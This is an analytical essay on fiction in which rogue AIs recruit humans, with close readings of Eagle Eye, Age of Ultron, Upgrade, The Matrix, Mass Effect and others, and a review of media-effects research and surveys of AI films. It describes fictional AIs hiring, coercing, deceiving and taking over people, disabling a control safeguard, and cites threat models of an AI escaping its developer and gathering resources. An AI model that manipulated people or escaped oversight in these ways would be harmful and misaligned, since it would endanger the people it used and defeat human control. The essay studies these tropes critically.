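# Rogue AI That Recruits Humans: The Fiction, Its Tropes and Its Effect on Ideas of AI Risk

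## What a recruitment story is and why the machine needs people

In many stories about artificial intelligence (AI), a machine that has stopped obeying the people in charge of it has no body, so it needs people to act for it outside the computer. An early scene in D. J. Caruso's thriller *Eagle Eye* (2008), described in Mark Bell's review for Film Threat (2008), is an example. After his twin brother's funeral, Jerry Shaw, a copy-shop assistant with almost no money, finds $750,000 in his bank account. At home he finds ammonium nitrate, weapons, and foreign passports in his own name. A woman's voice on the phone then tells him that the FBI will burst in within 30 seconds and that he must get out and follow directions. He stays, and the FBI arrests him.

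The caller is ARIIA, a computer under the Pentagon. It can ring any phone and watch through any networked camera, but it has no hands. In every story of this type, the software needs things done in the physical world and has to find somebody who can do them.

*Eagle Eye* only partly explains why its machine needs people. ARIIA needs Jerry because his identical twin put a biometric lock on the system, and Jerry can get past it. The machine seems to need nobody for most of the rest of its plan. It swings a crane through a wall to free Jerry from custody, kills a man with a power line and takes over armed military aircraft. Bell recalled Captain Kirk's question in a *Star Trek* film, "What does God need with a starship?", and could not see why a computer with such reach would bother with helpers at all.

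One possible reason the machine needs people is that human characters are easier to film. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, based on four workshops in 2017 and 2018, observes that film and television require bodies, and that storytelling in general favours human actors in human dramas. The report offers this as a reason why screen AIs so often look like people. It would explain human helpers just as well, since a bodiless computer is harder to film than two frightened strangers on the run. A film machine's reliance on people is therefore weak evidence about what a real system would do.

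### The terms

A rogue AI is an AI system, fictional or real, that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Security writers tend to have a greater threat in mind. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes a powerful, self-directed system as a possible new class of threat actor, alongside states and human groups.

Regulators prefer the phrase "loss of control", which overlaps with this but doesn't mean the same thing. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, applies the phrase to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a stricter definition of a "loss of control scenario", in which systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear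 path to regaining it. ARIIA is rogue as soon as it moves against the government, but it hardly meets the Safety Report's definition because two officers manage to wreck it.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Going rogue is a matter of conduct, so a system can be misaligned without going rogue. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that sufficient safety measures might keep an unaligned system under control. An instrumental goal, such as getting money, gaining access or staying switched on, is one sought only because it helps with another goal. Many researchers expect capable AI systems to pursue such goals whatever their final aims, and getting human help could be one of them.

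An AI recruits a person when it gets them to do something for it in the physical world, by any means from wages to force. The person, called the recruit, may not know they are helping an AI. In *Eagle Eye*, a schoolboy unknowingly carries the trigger of a bomb into the US Capitol inside his trumpet. Some recruits are also hosts, humans whose bodies or minds an AI occupies, controls or uses to reproduce itself.

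A trope is a plot device or motif that recurs across many works and audiences recognise. One example is the sinister computer's glowing eye, which GamesRadar+'s *Eagle Eye review* and Bell both note in ARIIA and connect to HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

A threat model is a researcher's explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, with what abilities and for what reason. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect a loss of control from public information, describes one in which an AI agent escapes its developer and then accumulates computing power, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure until significant harm follows. Recruits would come under labour. A threat model can resemble a film plot in outline, but a researcher has to account for every step, including those a screenwriter could skip without bothering the audience.

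### Neighbouring kinds of story

In *The Terminator* the machines have bodies and can hunt and kill without human help, so the drama comes from people fighting or fleeing them. The Royal Society traces this kind of story back to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots destroying their masters. It contrasts these stories with a smaller sub-genre in which the AI is not embodied, including Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Most recruitment stories belong to that sub-genre, but it also includes stories whose AIs are not rogue, such as the Culture novels, where the ruling Minds are benevolent.

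According to Fanlore's *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a fan-written wiki, a fictional AI was at first a machine or bank of machines in one place, while a robot could move about. Computer networks later let fictional AIs command drones, satellites and missiles. A machine with that much equipment has less need of people, which is roughly Bell's complaint about ARIIA. Fanlore describes the AIs in the television series *Person of Interest* as unusual because they achieve most of their goals through human agents. This is the opinion of well-read fans rather than a count, but it suggests that recruitment is uncommon in AI fiction. A borderline work can fairly be called a recruitment story when the machine's plan would fail if every person refused to help.

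Stories in which people use AI against other people also fall outside the subject, because in a recruitment story the AI directs the people. A government that uses a computer to spy on its citizens is still giving the orders. Researchers make much the same distinction between misuse of AI and loss of control. The two can overlap, and the threat model in *Signals in the Noise* allows for an AI that gets free because somebody stole it.

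### Five ways to get a person to act

An AI without a body, in fiction or outside it, has five broad ways to get a person to act for it.

- It hires: the recruit works for money or some other reward, which may be a promised share of power.
- It coerces: the recruit obeys to avoid harm, as when ARIIA tells Rachel Holloman, in the summary of The Washington Times (2008), that her young son will die unless she does exactly as instructed.
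- It deceives: the recruit acts on a false belief about who is asking or what the task is for.
- It converts: the recruit comes to share the machine's cause, or to worship the machine, as people do in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*.
- It occupies: the machine takes over the recruit's body or mind, and consent no longer comes into it.

You can usually tell which method is at work by what would make the recruit stop. A hired recruit stops when the pay stops, a coerced one when the threat ends, a deceived one on learning the truth, and a convert on losing faith, while a host cannot stop at all. Plots often mix these methods. The $750,000 in Jerry's account looks like wages but works as a threat, because together with the explosives it makes him look like a terrorist and leaves him nobody to trust but the caller. He also does not know at first that the caller is a computer, so he is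 both deceived and coerced.

### How fiction could change beliefs

Two theories from media research bear on whether these stories affect what audiences think about real AI. They concern different time spans, and researchers test them in different ways.

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a medium or genre shifts beliefs about the world towards what it usually shows. George Gerbner and four colleagues explain it in a chapter of Bryant and Zillmann's *Media Effects* (2002). Their project, which began in 1967, has two stages. Coders first record what recurs across all sorts of programmes in week-long samples of television drama. Interviewers then ask people about the real world, not about television, and the researchers compare heavy and light viewers within the same demographic group. The "cultivation differential" is how much more often the heavy viewers give the answer that fits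 the world on screen. In a study of AI, coders might find that most computers on television turn on their makers, and interviewers would then ask how likely a real computer is to do so.

The average effect size across roughly 400 samples since the 1970s is about 0.11, which is small but has held steady for decades.

Applying the theory to AI films takes some care. Gerbner's group was describing television as a whole, which they thought viewers could hardly avoid, and they doubted that researchers could isolate the effect of one type of programme. The pooled data partly support them, since the link is stronger for total viewing than for viewing of a genre. Rogue computers are presumably a small part of what a heavy viewer sees, and computers that recruit people are a smaller part still.

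People who already fear AI may choose films about it, so the fear may come before the viewing. Gerbner's group call the question of which comes first "misleading and irrelevant", because people are born into a world where television is already everywhere. That argument is reasonable for television as a whole, but much weaker for a genre that people choose and pay to see.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, which psychologists think makes the story's content more persuasive. The idea comes from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who leaves home, loses touch with parts of it and comes back somewhat changed. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) wrote a questionnaire to measure it, with 15 items on a seven-point scale about such things as how easily readers could picture the events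 and whether their minds wandered. Most of their participants read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs afterwards that agreed more with the story, and they found fewer false notes in it.

That pattern could simply mean that absorbed readers differ from bored ones in some other way. So in a fourth experiment, with 258 people and a different story, Green and Brock used reading instructions to alter absorption directly. When absorption fell, agreement with the story fell too. Telling readers that a story was fact or fiction generally made no difference to absorption or agreement. If that holds for films, knowing that ARIIA is made up would do little to keep a viewer from being persuaded.

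Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers argue less with what they read, and that a vivid story can affect them rather like first-hand experience. Attachment to the characters may add to this. These effects depend on the story keeping people absorbed. In *Narrative Transportation*, their review of the field, Green and Appel (2024) conclude that a story far from everyday life can still absorb people, provided it seems plausible on its own terms. A viewer who chuckles at the plot, as Bell did at *Eagle Eye*, is unlikely to be persuaded.

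The bigger doubt is how long the effect lasts. Most of the studies that Green and Appel review measured it immediately or soon after the story. They cite one meta-analysis in which stories did better than other kinds of message at changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour over time, but the long-term effect on beliefs, the category that includes an expectation that AI will turn on people, was not significant.

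### What each kind of evidence can show

Close reading can show what a work contains and how its plot fits together, but not how common the plot is or how it affects people. It also depends on describing the work accurately, and accounts can differ even on simple details. Bell puts Jerry's bank balance at $750,000, while GamesRadar+ puts it at $751,000,000. The Royal Society's account is also a reading, though a well-informed one. It summarises discussions among more than 150 experts, focuses on the English-speaking West, and includes no measurements of audiences.

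Counting the works that use a trope can show how common it is within the chosen sample. An analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at the Royal Society's workshops, found that control and its loss recur in films about AI. Such counts don't measure what viewers take from the films. Gerbner's group treated patterns in programmes as only "potential lessons" and ran separate surveys to find out whether viewers had absorbed them.

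Threat models show whether a route to harm is coherent and what abilities it would take, but not whether any system has those abilities or would use them. Uuk and colleagues checked how well experiments support eight properties that threat models rely on, including persuasion. They rated 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use, and the systems they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is well out of date for current models.

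A real case shows that something can happen, but not how often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks. Researchers also need to check closely who started each case, since a person may have told the AI to seek help. The most serious cases may come too late to learn from, because, as *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) points out, loss of control is fully observable only after it has happened.

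Surveys and interviews record what people say they believe, and sometimes where they think they got those beliefs. A survey can show that viewers of AI films worry more than other people, but it cannot by itself show that the films made them worry. To show that, researchers need experiments that randomly assign who sees the film. These experiments are usually narrow, using one story or clip and asking questions soon afterwards. Researchers can also run experiments on AI models by training them on chosen stories and observing what they do. The cause is even clearer in these experiments, but it remains an open question whether a model that behaves a certain way in a test would do the same in ordinary use, which Uuk and colleagues ask about laboratory tests in general.

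## Revenge, promised power and the human host

Recruitment stories repeatedly use a few devices to explain why somebody serves the machine. Some recruits want revenge, for reasons that may have nothing to do with computers. The machine can also promise power to somebody who has no grudge. In stories with a human host, the machine controls a person's body and so has no need to persuade them. A handful of well-known works show how these tropes operate, but not how common they are.

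### Revenge

In a story, either the machine or the person who helps it can want revenge, but only the person's desire for revenge leads them to join the machine.

AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), may be the most hateful machine in science fiction. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a vast underground computer to run a world war too big for people to coordinate. The American one becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. After 109 years, the five cross its caverns in search of canned food, but when they find it they have nothing to open the cans with.

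AM recruits nobody. It can alter the minds and bodies of the five survivors as it likes, so it could presumably make them obedient, but it has no task for them and uses the power to make them wretched. Ellison explained its hatred by comparing AM to an unloved child: it has enormous mental powers but is still a mass of metal and electronics that can't go anywhere. Other bodiless machines in fiction have the same problem and look for people to act for them, but AM has killed nearly everyone who could have helped. Hatred of all humanity is hard to combine with recruitment because every possible helper is also an intended victim. A machine that hates everyone but still needs people has to hide its hatred from them.

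Revenge gives a fictional machine a motive that readers grasp at once, whether or not a real system could bear a grudge. Ellison needs to say little about AM's programming except that its makers limited it and it resents them. Hatred also gives AM something to lose, because it needs living victims. Ted, the narrator, realises that AM can stop the five captives from killing themselves but not from killing each other. He and Ellen, another captive, kill the other three with spears of ice, and then he kills her. AM cannot bring them back. In its rage, it turns Ted, its only remaining victim, into a soft, slow creature without a mouth.

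In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the recruits have the grievance. Tony Stark, a weapons maker turned superhero, builds Ultron with a colleague as a global defence program. Ultron wakes, decides that saving the Earth means wiping out humanity, and escapes. It then wins over Pietro and Wanda Maximoff, twins from an invented East European country. Pietro can run at enormous speed, and Wanda can get into people's minds. When they were children, a shell made by Stark's company killed their parents. Pietro tells Ultron that he and Wanda lay trapped for two days beside a second shell with Stark's name on it, waiting for it to explode.

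Ultron has to offer the twins very little. They already want what it appears to want, ask for no pay, and have abilities it lacks. When Stark and the other Avengers catch up with them at an arms dealer's base, Wanda gives the heroes visions that take most of them out of the fight. Ultron also seems to share the twins' loathing of Stark, and cuts off the dealer's arm in a rage when the dealer notices Ultron's resemblance to Stark.

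But the twins want to punish one man, while Ultron plans to kill everybody. The alliance lasts until Ultron starts loading itself into a new body, when Wanda reads its mind, sees the plan, and immediately turns against it with Pietro. Ultron had deceived them mostly by leaving out the full extent of its plan.

The grudge also keeps the twins likeable. Viewers can see why they hate Stark, who did sell the weapons, so the film needs little explanation for the twins to join the heroes in the last battle. Pietro dies shielding one of the Avengers from gunfire. Wanda's anger then helps Ultron again, this time by accident. She leaves her post to avenge Pietro by destroying Ultron's main body, and one of Ultron's drones slips past and switches on the device meant to cause the extinction.

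Ultron treats Helen Cho differently. It needs this scientist's synthetic tissue for its new body, but she is a friend of the Avengers, so she has no grievance for it to exploit. It enslaves her mind with an alien sceptre instead. The film is a borderline recruitment story because drones do most of Ultron's fighting, but Ultron still needs Cho's skill to make the body.

### Promised power

Cypher, a member of the rebel crew in *The Matrix* (1999), has nobody to avenge and betrays the crew for a more comfortable life. Machines have won a war against humanity and keep people in pods as a source of energy, occupying their minds with a simulation of ordinary life called the Matrix. The rebels freed Cypher from his pod, and after nine years of cold quarters and bad food he wishes they hadn't. Over a steak in a simulated restaurant, he agrees to hand over his captain, Morpheus, to Agent Smith, a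 program that polices the Matrix. In return, the machines will put him back in the simulation with no memory of having left. He also asks to be rich and important, perhaps as an actor, though he knows that even this modest power will be simulated.

The machines need Cypher's help to capture Morpheus, who has so far evaded them and who knows the access codes to the computers of Zion, the last human city. Cypher leads the crew into an ambush. He then leaves the simulation, shoots two shipmates and kills two more by unplugging them while their minds are still inside. Tank, one of the men he shot, recovers enough to kill him before he can unplug anyone else.

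The Matrix never shows whether the machines would have kept their promise to Cypher. They had little apparent reason to, since he had asked to forget the deal and could not have complained if they broke it. His role in the story is to give the audience a human to blame. Viewers don't expect loyalty from the machines, which are enemies in a war, but they do expect it from Cypher, who has shared meals with the people he kills.

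Saren, one of the main villains of the video game *Mass Effect* (2007), goes through a fuller sequence of offer, service and betrayal. He is an alien and an elite agent of the council that governs much of the galaxy. He serves Sovereign, one of the Reapers, a fleet of conscious starships that wipe out advanced civilisations every 50,000 years. (Later games reveal that an AI created the Reapers after turning on the species that had built it to preserve life.) Saren hopes above all for survival, and believes that by serving Sovereign he can show the Reapers that living beings are useful and persuade them to spare some.

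The game explains unusually well why a gigantic warship needs a helper. The Reapers normally invade through the Citadel, the space station where the council sits, which is secretly a gateway they built. Survivors of an earlier extinction sabotaged it, so the Reapers can no longer open it from a distance. Somebody has to get inside and undo the damage, so Saren attacks the station with an army of lesser machines. The computer in *Eagle Eye* has a much weaker reason for needing a human, a single biometric lock.

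Saren bargains for survival, but Sovereign betrays him well before he has finished the job. Anyone who spends time near a Reaper slowly loses the ability to think independently, a process the game calls indoctrination. Benezia, a respected elder who joined Saren hoping to steer him on to a gentler path, finds that she has been indoctrinated too. By the time Saren explains his reasons to the player, they may not be his own. If the player persuades him in the final confrontation, he resists the influence long enough to kill himself. Otherwise the player has to kill him. Either way, Sovereign takes control of his corpse through its implants and uses it as a host to continue the fight.

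The Illusive Man makes the same mistake in *Mass Effect 3* (2012). He leads an organisation that wants humanity to dominate the galaxy, and he thinks he can achieve this by controlling the Reapers. He puts their technology into his body, and it ends up controlling him.

Sylens, a self-taught researcher in the game *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), works for a rogue AI named HADES but gets away in time. The game is set about a thousand years after runaway military robots destroyed all life on Earth. An AI named GAIA has since brought life back. HADES was the part of GAIA responsible for wiping the planet clean if an attempt went wrong, so that GAIA could start again. It has broken loose and is trying to do its job on a world that is now full of people. Sylens's society has lost nearly all knowledge of the past. HADES has that knowledge, and he agrees to work for it in return for answers.

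Sylens mainly helps HADES by finding it more people. He helps to set up a cult, the Eclipse, whose members believe HADES is a dark power from their own religion and dig up ancient war machines on its orders. HADES thus gains a labour force by bargaining with one man, while the labourers work out of faith and never learn the terms. Once HADES no longer needs Sylens, it tries to have the cult kill him. He escapes and secretly guides the heroine, Aloy, until she defeats HADES. In the closing scene, he has trapped what is left of it in a device and is looking forward to questioning it.

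In his novel *Neuromancer* (1984), William Gibson compares such bargains to a pact with the devil. An officer of the Turing police, who keep AIs from growing too powerful, confronts Case, a hacker in a crew that an AI has assembled. She tells him that people dreamed of "pacts with demons" for thousands of years, and that such things are only now possible. Then she asks what the AI is paying him.

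Her comparison fits Sylens best. Faust, in the German legend, is a scholar who has run out of things to learn from books and gives his soul for knowledge and power. In Christopher Marlowe's play *Doctor Faustus*, the devil serves him for 24 years before collecting the soul, so Faustus receives more or less what he was promised. Cypher, Saren and Sylens, by contrast, have to serve the machine first. By the time their reward is due, the machine has what it wanted, and nobody can make it keep its promise. A writer can get a betrayal out of such a deal without making the machine especially wicked, because it would gain nothing by keeping its word.

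Scholars also connect AI fiction with stories in which somebody makes a creature and then fears that it will outgrow its maker and take charge. *Imagining Artificial Intelligence as Sentient Synthetic Anthropomorphs* (Kidd, 2023), a thesis on film and television, draws on an article in which Hermann points to the Jewish legend of the Golem and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. These stories fit Tony Stark very well, but not Cypher, Saren or Sylens, who built nothing. Their fault, unlike Frankenstein's, is agreeing to work with something they knew from the start was dangerous.

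### The human host

On screen, a human host gives a visible form to a machine that has no body. Kidd, following the Royal Society, notes that audiences identify more easily with an AI when an actor is expressing human emotions. A well-known voice can partly achieve this, as Scarlett Johansson's does for Samantha, the bodiless AI in *Her* (2013). With a host, the audience has often met the person before the machine takes over, and then sees the machine controlling someone familiar, among friends who haven't noticed the change.

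In the television series *Westworld* (2016–22), the "hosts" are androids rather than humans, and they are hosts in the ordinary sense, entertaining paying human guests in a theme park. Kidd, who discusses the series alongside another about household androids, reads it as moving towards a sympathetic portrayal of the androids. The series also reverses the trope of the human host when the company that owns the park tries to put a copy of its dead founder's mind into an android body.

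Stories about human hosts differ mainly in how much of the person survives. In the *Matrix* films, this varies even for a single villain, Smith. Smith and the other Agents appear in the simulation by taking over the body of anyone whose mind is wired into it. If somebody shoots an Agent, the host dies and the Agent moves to another. In *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), Smith leaves a host who survives but looks confused.

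In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Smith, a program that has broken with the other machines, can copy itself onto anyone it touches inside the simulation. It overwrites the mind of Bane, a rebel, as he waits to leave, then exits in his place and wakes in the real world in his body. Bane's crewmates suspect nothing. When the fleet goes out to defend Zion, Smith sets off one ship's electromagnetic weapon too early, which disables the other ships and lets the machines through. The machines have thousands of armed robots, but none of them could have walked aboard and stood next to the controls, as Smith could in a human body. Smith dislikes having a body, and in the next film complains about having to think inside rotting meat.

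In the second season of *Star Trek: Discovery* (2019), an AI called Control wants a human host's rank as much as his body. Control assesses threats for Section 31, a secret intelligence service. After killing several admirals and giving orders through holograms of them, it injects Captain Leland, a senior officer of the service, with microscopic machines and takes him over, gaining his face and authority. Leland's body is useful chiefly for deceiving other recruits, because officers who would never knowingly obey a computer carry out Control's instructions when they seem to come from him.

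Armitage, the commanding figure in *Neuromancer*, is a personality that the AI Wintermute built in the body of Colonel Willis Corto, a soldier who came back badly injured from a disastrous raid on the Soviet Union and later lost his mind. Wintermute reached Corto in a hospital through an experimental computer-based treatment. As Armitage, he can meet people, pay them and frighten them, which Wintermute can't do in person. Late in the novel the false personality collapses and Corto returns, believing the raid is still going on, and Wintermute ejects him into space. Corto never had a chance to agree to any of this. His case is perhaps the most pitiable of these, because the AI chose him for the damage other people had already done to him.

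In the *Doctor Who* serial "The War Machines" (1966), WOTAN is a computer in London's Post Office Tower that its makers are about to connect to other computers around the world. It concludes that people are an obstacle to progress and hypnotises a number of them, some over the telephone, to build armed mobile computers called War Machines in a warehouse. It wants these people only as workers and does not seek a human host. The hypnosis does not draw on anything they want or fear. It is also temporary, which makes this the gentlest version of the trope, as one might expect from a family programme. The Doctor captures one of the War Machines and sends it back to destroy WOTAN, and the people under its control come to their senses.

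In *Demon Seed* (1977), a supercomputer called Proteus IV wants to escape its existence as a mind without a body. It takes over the automated house of Susan Harris, the estranged wife of its inventor, locks her in and impregnates her by force to have a child that is part human and part machine. Proteus also threatens her, but it has no work for her to do. She is a host in the biological sense, and the film's horror depends on her remaining fully conscious and unwilling throughout. STEM, the implant in *Upgrade*, also wants a body, and a lawsuit alleges that a chatbot sought a robot body.

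A recruit who serves for revenge or a reward can change sides, as the twins and Sylens both do. Other characters have to free, kill or abandon a host, who can't choose to change sides. This raises the stakes but removes a source of suspense, since viewers don't wonder what Bane will decide. *Upgrade* keeps that suspense by making its hero a host in stages, so he can still make choices for most of the film.

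### *Upgrade*, step by step

Leigh Whannell's *Upgrade* (2018) combines the revenge and host plots. A widower's desire for revenge leads him to hand over his body to a machine little by little. The audience learns of the machine's plan only near the end, so the events are easier to follow in chronological order.

STEM is a chip that can run the movements of a human body. When the story begins, its inventor, Eron Keen, a celebrated and reclusive technologist, already obeys it in every part of his life. STEM wants to become human. Keen can give it money, a laboratory and a respectable front, but it needs a body of its own.

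In 2046, Grey Trace, a mechanic who dislikes modern technology, delivers a restored car to Keen's house with his wife, Asha. On the way home, their self-driving car goes out of control and crashes. Four attackers murder Asha and shoot Grey in the neck, severing his spinal cord. Their leader, Fisk, reveals much later that their job was to paralyse Grey so that he could receive the implant.

Months afterwards, Grey still can't move his limbs and has tried to kill himself. Cortez, the detective on the case, has not identified the attackers. Keen visits Grey and offers him STEM. Grey agrees to the operation and regains the use of his arms and legs, but he has to sign a non-disclosure agreement that requires him to keep pretending to be paralysed. Cortez later rules him out as a suspect because she believes he can't walk. The secrecy also means he can't tell the police, or even his mother, what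 is in his neck, which leaves him with only the chip for company.

STEM first speaks to Grey while he is reviewing drone footage of the murder. It offers to help him find the killers and quickly identifies one of them, Serk, from the video. Ultron happened to find two people who already hated Tony Stark, whereas the murder that Grey wants to avenge was part of STEM's plan.

Grey breaks into Serk's house, and Serk comes home and attacks him. STEM says it can save Grey if he lets it take over for the moment. Grey agrees, and watches his own hands kill Serk in self-defence with almost no effort. He later gives STEM control again, in cold blood, so that it can torture the next attacker, Tolan, for the ringleader's name. Tolan also dies.

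Keen, who has been tracking the chip, tries to shut it down remotely, and Grey's limbs begin to fail. STEM directs him to a nearby hacker, who removes a safeguard, the input guard, just before Fisk arrives. To Grey this looks like a rescue, and in a sense it is, since he would otherwise have been helpless when Fisk came in, but it also means STEM no longer needs his permission to control his body.

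When Grey is back at home and wants to give up the hunt, STEM warns him that Fisk will track them down and kill them, then tells him that the hack has given it free use of his body. It drives him to Fisk against his will, and on the way it makes an automated car crash into Cortez, who is following. Grey had a reasonable motive each time he agreed to something, whether it was the surgery, the secrecy, the loan of his body in a fight or the removal of the guard, but by the time he refuses, his refusal has no effect.

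STEM still needs Grey's help to fight Fisk, whose implants make him faster. Grey taunts Fisk about the death of Fisk's brother, Serk, and Fisk loses his composure long enough for STEM to win. Messages on Fisk's phone lead Grey to Keen, whom STEM now also wants dead. Keen confesses at gunpoint that STEM was giving the orders, and STEM kills him. Whether or not STEM planned it that way, Grey's revenge has by this point removed the witnesses, both the men who attacked him and the inventor who could have explained everything.

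Whannell makes the audience complicit in STEM's takeover. The fights are the main pleasure of *Upgrade*, and viewers who have sat through Asha's murder are likely to want STEM to take control when Serk attacks. The crew attached a phone to the lead actor, Logan Marshall-Green, and had the camera follow its gyroscope, so the picture tilts and swings with his body. Marshall-Green based his movements under STEM's control on a robot in the video game *Overwatch*. A human host is also cheap to film, since STEM needs only a voice and an actor who can move as if someone else controlled his body. *Upgrade* cost about $3 million, against a net $365 million for *Age of Ultron*, though the superhero film had many other expenses.

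The plan depends on breaking Grey's mind, so a contented volunteer would have been no use to STEM. Otherwise the plan would be absurdly wasteful, because Keen could surely have found a willing patient who was already paralysed, and nobody would have had to die. Mark Bell had a similar complaint about *Eagle Eye*. In the last scene, Grey fights STEM for control of his own arm, stabs himself in the hand and appears to shoot himself. He then dreams that he wakes in a hospital bed, able to move, with Asha beside him telling him that he has been unconscious for two days since the crash. STEM explains to Cortez that the strain has finally broken Grey's mind, as it had intended, because only then could it have the body to itself. The murder, the hunt and the killings had worn Grey down until he preferred a dream to his own life. STEM then shoots Cortez and walks out of the house.

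## What counts of AI films and series show

Several researchers have put the same questions to large numbers of AI stories, though recruitment was not what they were looking for.

### Screen lessons and expert advice

Most people know AI mainly through science fiction, as Christopher Noessel points out in *Untold AI video* (2020), so the stories it leaves out matter. Noessel, who blogs about computer interfaces in science fiction, had looked for those missing stories in *Untold AI* (2018), a study of films and series from *Metropolis* (1927) onwards. He tagged each work with its "takeaways", the conclusions a viewer could draw from it about AI. He then collected manifestos on how people ought to develop AI, reduced them to one list of "imperatives", and matched the takeaways against the imperatives.

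Films and series covered 22 of the imperatives and left out 27. The number left out rose to 29 when Noessel added two more manifestos, one of which he had helped to write. Half of the 22 concern the machine itself, for instance that its goals should agree with ours and that people should be able to unplug it without retaliation. The missing ones include explaining an AI's decisions, funding research, settling who is liable for harm and teaching legislators about the technology. Noessel says some are missing because building things is slow and repetitive and makes poor cinema.

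One of the 22 imperatives, to prevent "economic persuasion of people by AI", comes close to recruitment. The phrase could cover both hiring people and putting financial pressure on them. Another is to watch for malicious AI and for AIs that pursue instrumental goals. None of the 27 missing imperatives is about an AI that persuades, deceives or hires anyone. One is about keeping AI out of the hands of criminals, who would be the ones using it, and another is about AI upending people's jobs. By Noessel's reckoning, then, film and television already tell stories about manipulation. His count doesn't show how often, since a single work is enough to make a match.

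Noessel also found 12 lessons that appear only in fiction. One is that AI cannot fool us, because people will always notice some difference from a person. *Untold AI* treats this as a harmful mistake, because people are fooled all the time, especially when they are busy or want to believe. Other works in the survey, including *Metropolis*, carry the opposite lesson. Another of the 12 is that AI will want to become human, which drives STEM in *Upgrade*. Noessel grants that an AI might have good reason to pass for human, but he sees little sense in it wanting to be one or wanting hybrid offspring, as Proteus IV does in *Demon Seed*. He is equally critical of villains that act from human motives such as revenge. So two of the most familiar devices in recruitment stories have no counterpart in what the experts urge, while economic pressure does.

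Noessel then ranked the works. He gave each one a point for every takeaway that matched an imperative, took off five for every myth it repeated, and multiplied the total by its critics' score on Rotten Tomatoes. *Person of Interest* came first, and the issues it illustrated included "social engineering through economic coercion". *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), in which a defence computer merges with another, forces people to obey and tells them to build a home for a stronger machine, came third. *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot called Ava gets a young programmer to help her escape, came sixth. At least three of the top ten are about machines that get people to act for them.

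The ranking is only a rough guide to realism. Noessel did the tagging himself and describes it as interpretation that is open to debate, and the critics' scores reflect a film's quality as well as its accuracy.

### How many fictional AIs lack a body

About 74% of the AIs in Noessel's survey are robots. The specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar impression, and complained that the usual story is about a humanoid servant or killer. If the figure is roughly right, machines without a robot body make up only about a quarter of AIs on screen. Robots such as Ava recruit people too, but the purest form of the recruitment story, in which the AI has no robot body, is probably in a minority.

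Bodiless machines may be more common in written fiction. For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with critics and a writer from Japan's science fiction writers' association to choose 115 fictional AIs, of which 93 first appeared in novels and only seven in films. Two experts scored each AI on qualities such as friendliness, consciousness, learning, network connection and physical presence, and the researchers clustered those with similar scores.

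The AIs fall into four types: 46 human-like characters, 26 "buddies" such as intelligent vehicles, 25 AIs that work as infrastructure, and 18 simple machines. HAL is a buddy because it is built into a spaceship and works with the crew. Wintermute, from *Neuromancer*, and Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, are infrastructure. Infrastructure AIs scored 0.98 out of 1 for network connection but 0.61 for physical presence, while the other three types scored above 0.9 for physical presence. No example of infrastructure AI dates from before 1970.

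Infrastructure AIs are the most likely to need physical help from humans, and they scored 0.82 for friendliness, almost the same as the human-like characters. The differences in friendliness between the types were not statistically significant, and a single score doesn't distinguish real goodwill from charm. The experts picked the 115 for their variety, influence and originality, so 25 out of 115 is not a reliable estimate of the share of such machines in science fiction.

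### Fighting machines and machines that give orders

For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (2025), Peiro, Loup and Aroles searched the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) for films about robots and AI, found 113, and collected 565 pages of synopses. A program called Alceste split the text into short units and grouped those that shared vocabulary. It could sort 73% of the units into six classes, which the researchers then named.

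| Class | Share of classified text | Typical words or films |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.07% | gun, shoot, door; the *Terminator* films |
| Support | 22.11% | ship, battle, rebel; the *Star Wars* films |
| Relationship | 16.81% | human, created, future; *Blade Runner* |
| Production | 13.95% | must, need, suggest; *Interstellar* |
| Rule | 11.78% | says, ask, phone; the *Matrix* trilogy, *Eagle Eye* |
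| Institution | 8.28% | president, soviet, military; *Colossus*, *WarGames* |

These shares count text rather than films, so a long franchise with detailed synopses has a large effect on them. Even so, the two classes full of chases and battles make up almost half of the classified text.

Recruitment would most naturally fall under "rule", which Peiro and colleagues describe as a system that dictates what people do. They note how much telephones matter in these films, but the phones serve different purposes. ARIIA uses them to give orders in *Eagle Eye*, whereas characters in the *Matrix* films use them to enter and leave the simulation. The computer in *Colossus* also rules by command, but the film ends up in another class because its synopsis is full of references to governments and armies. Software that groups words can find films with similar descriptions, but it will miss the similarity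 between two machines that treat people the same way in different settings.

### How often the AI is the villain

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the data newsletter Stat Significant, is the largest and crudest count. It used a trained model to identify films with an AI character from more than 24,000 Wikipedia summaries and label each character friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade, after increases in the 1980s and from the 2010s. It is the villain about half the time, a proportion that has hardly changed in seventy years.

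The definition covers any robot or sentient assistant, and the newsletter gives no error rate for the model. The choice between friend and foe also suits a film like *Terminator 2* poorly, because it has both. Still, a steady half does not fit well with the idea that AI on screen has recently become more hostile.

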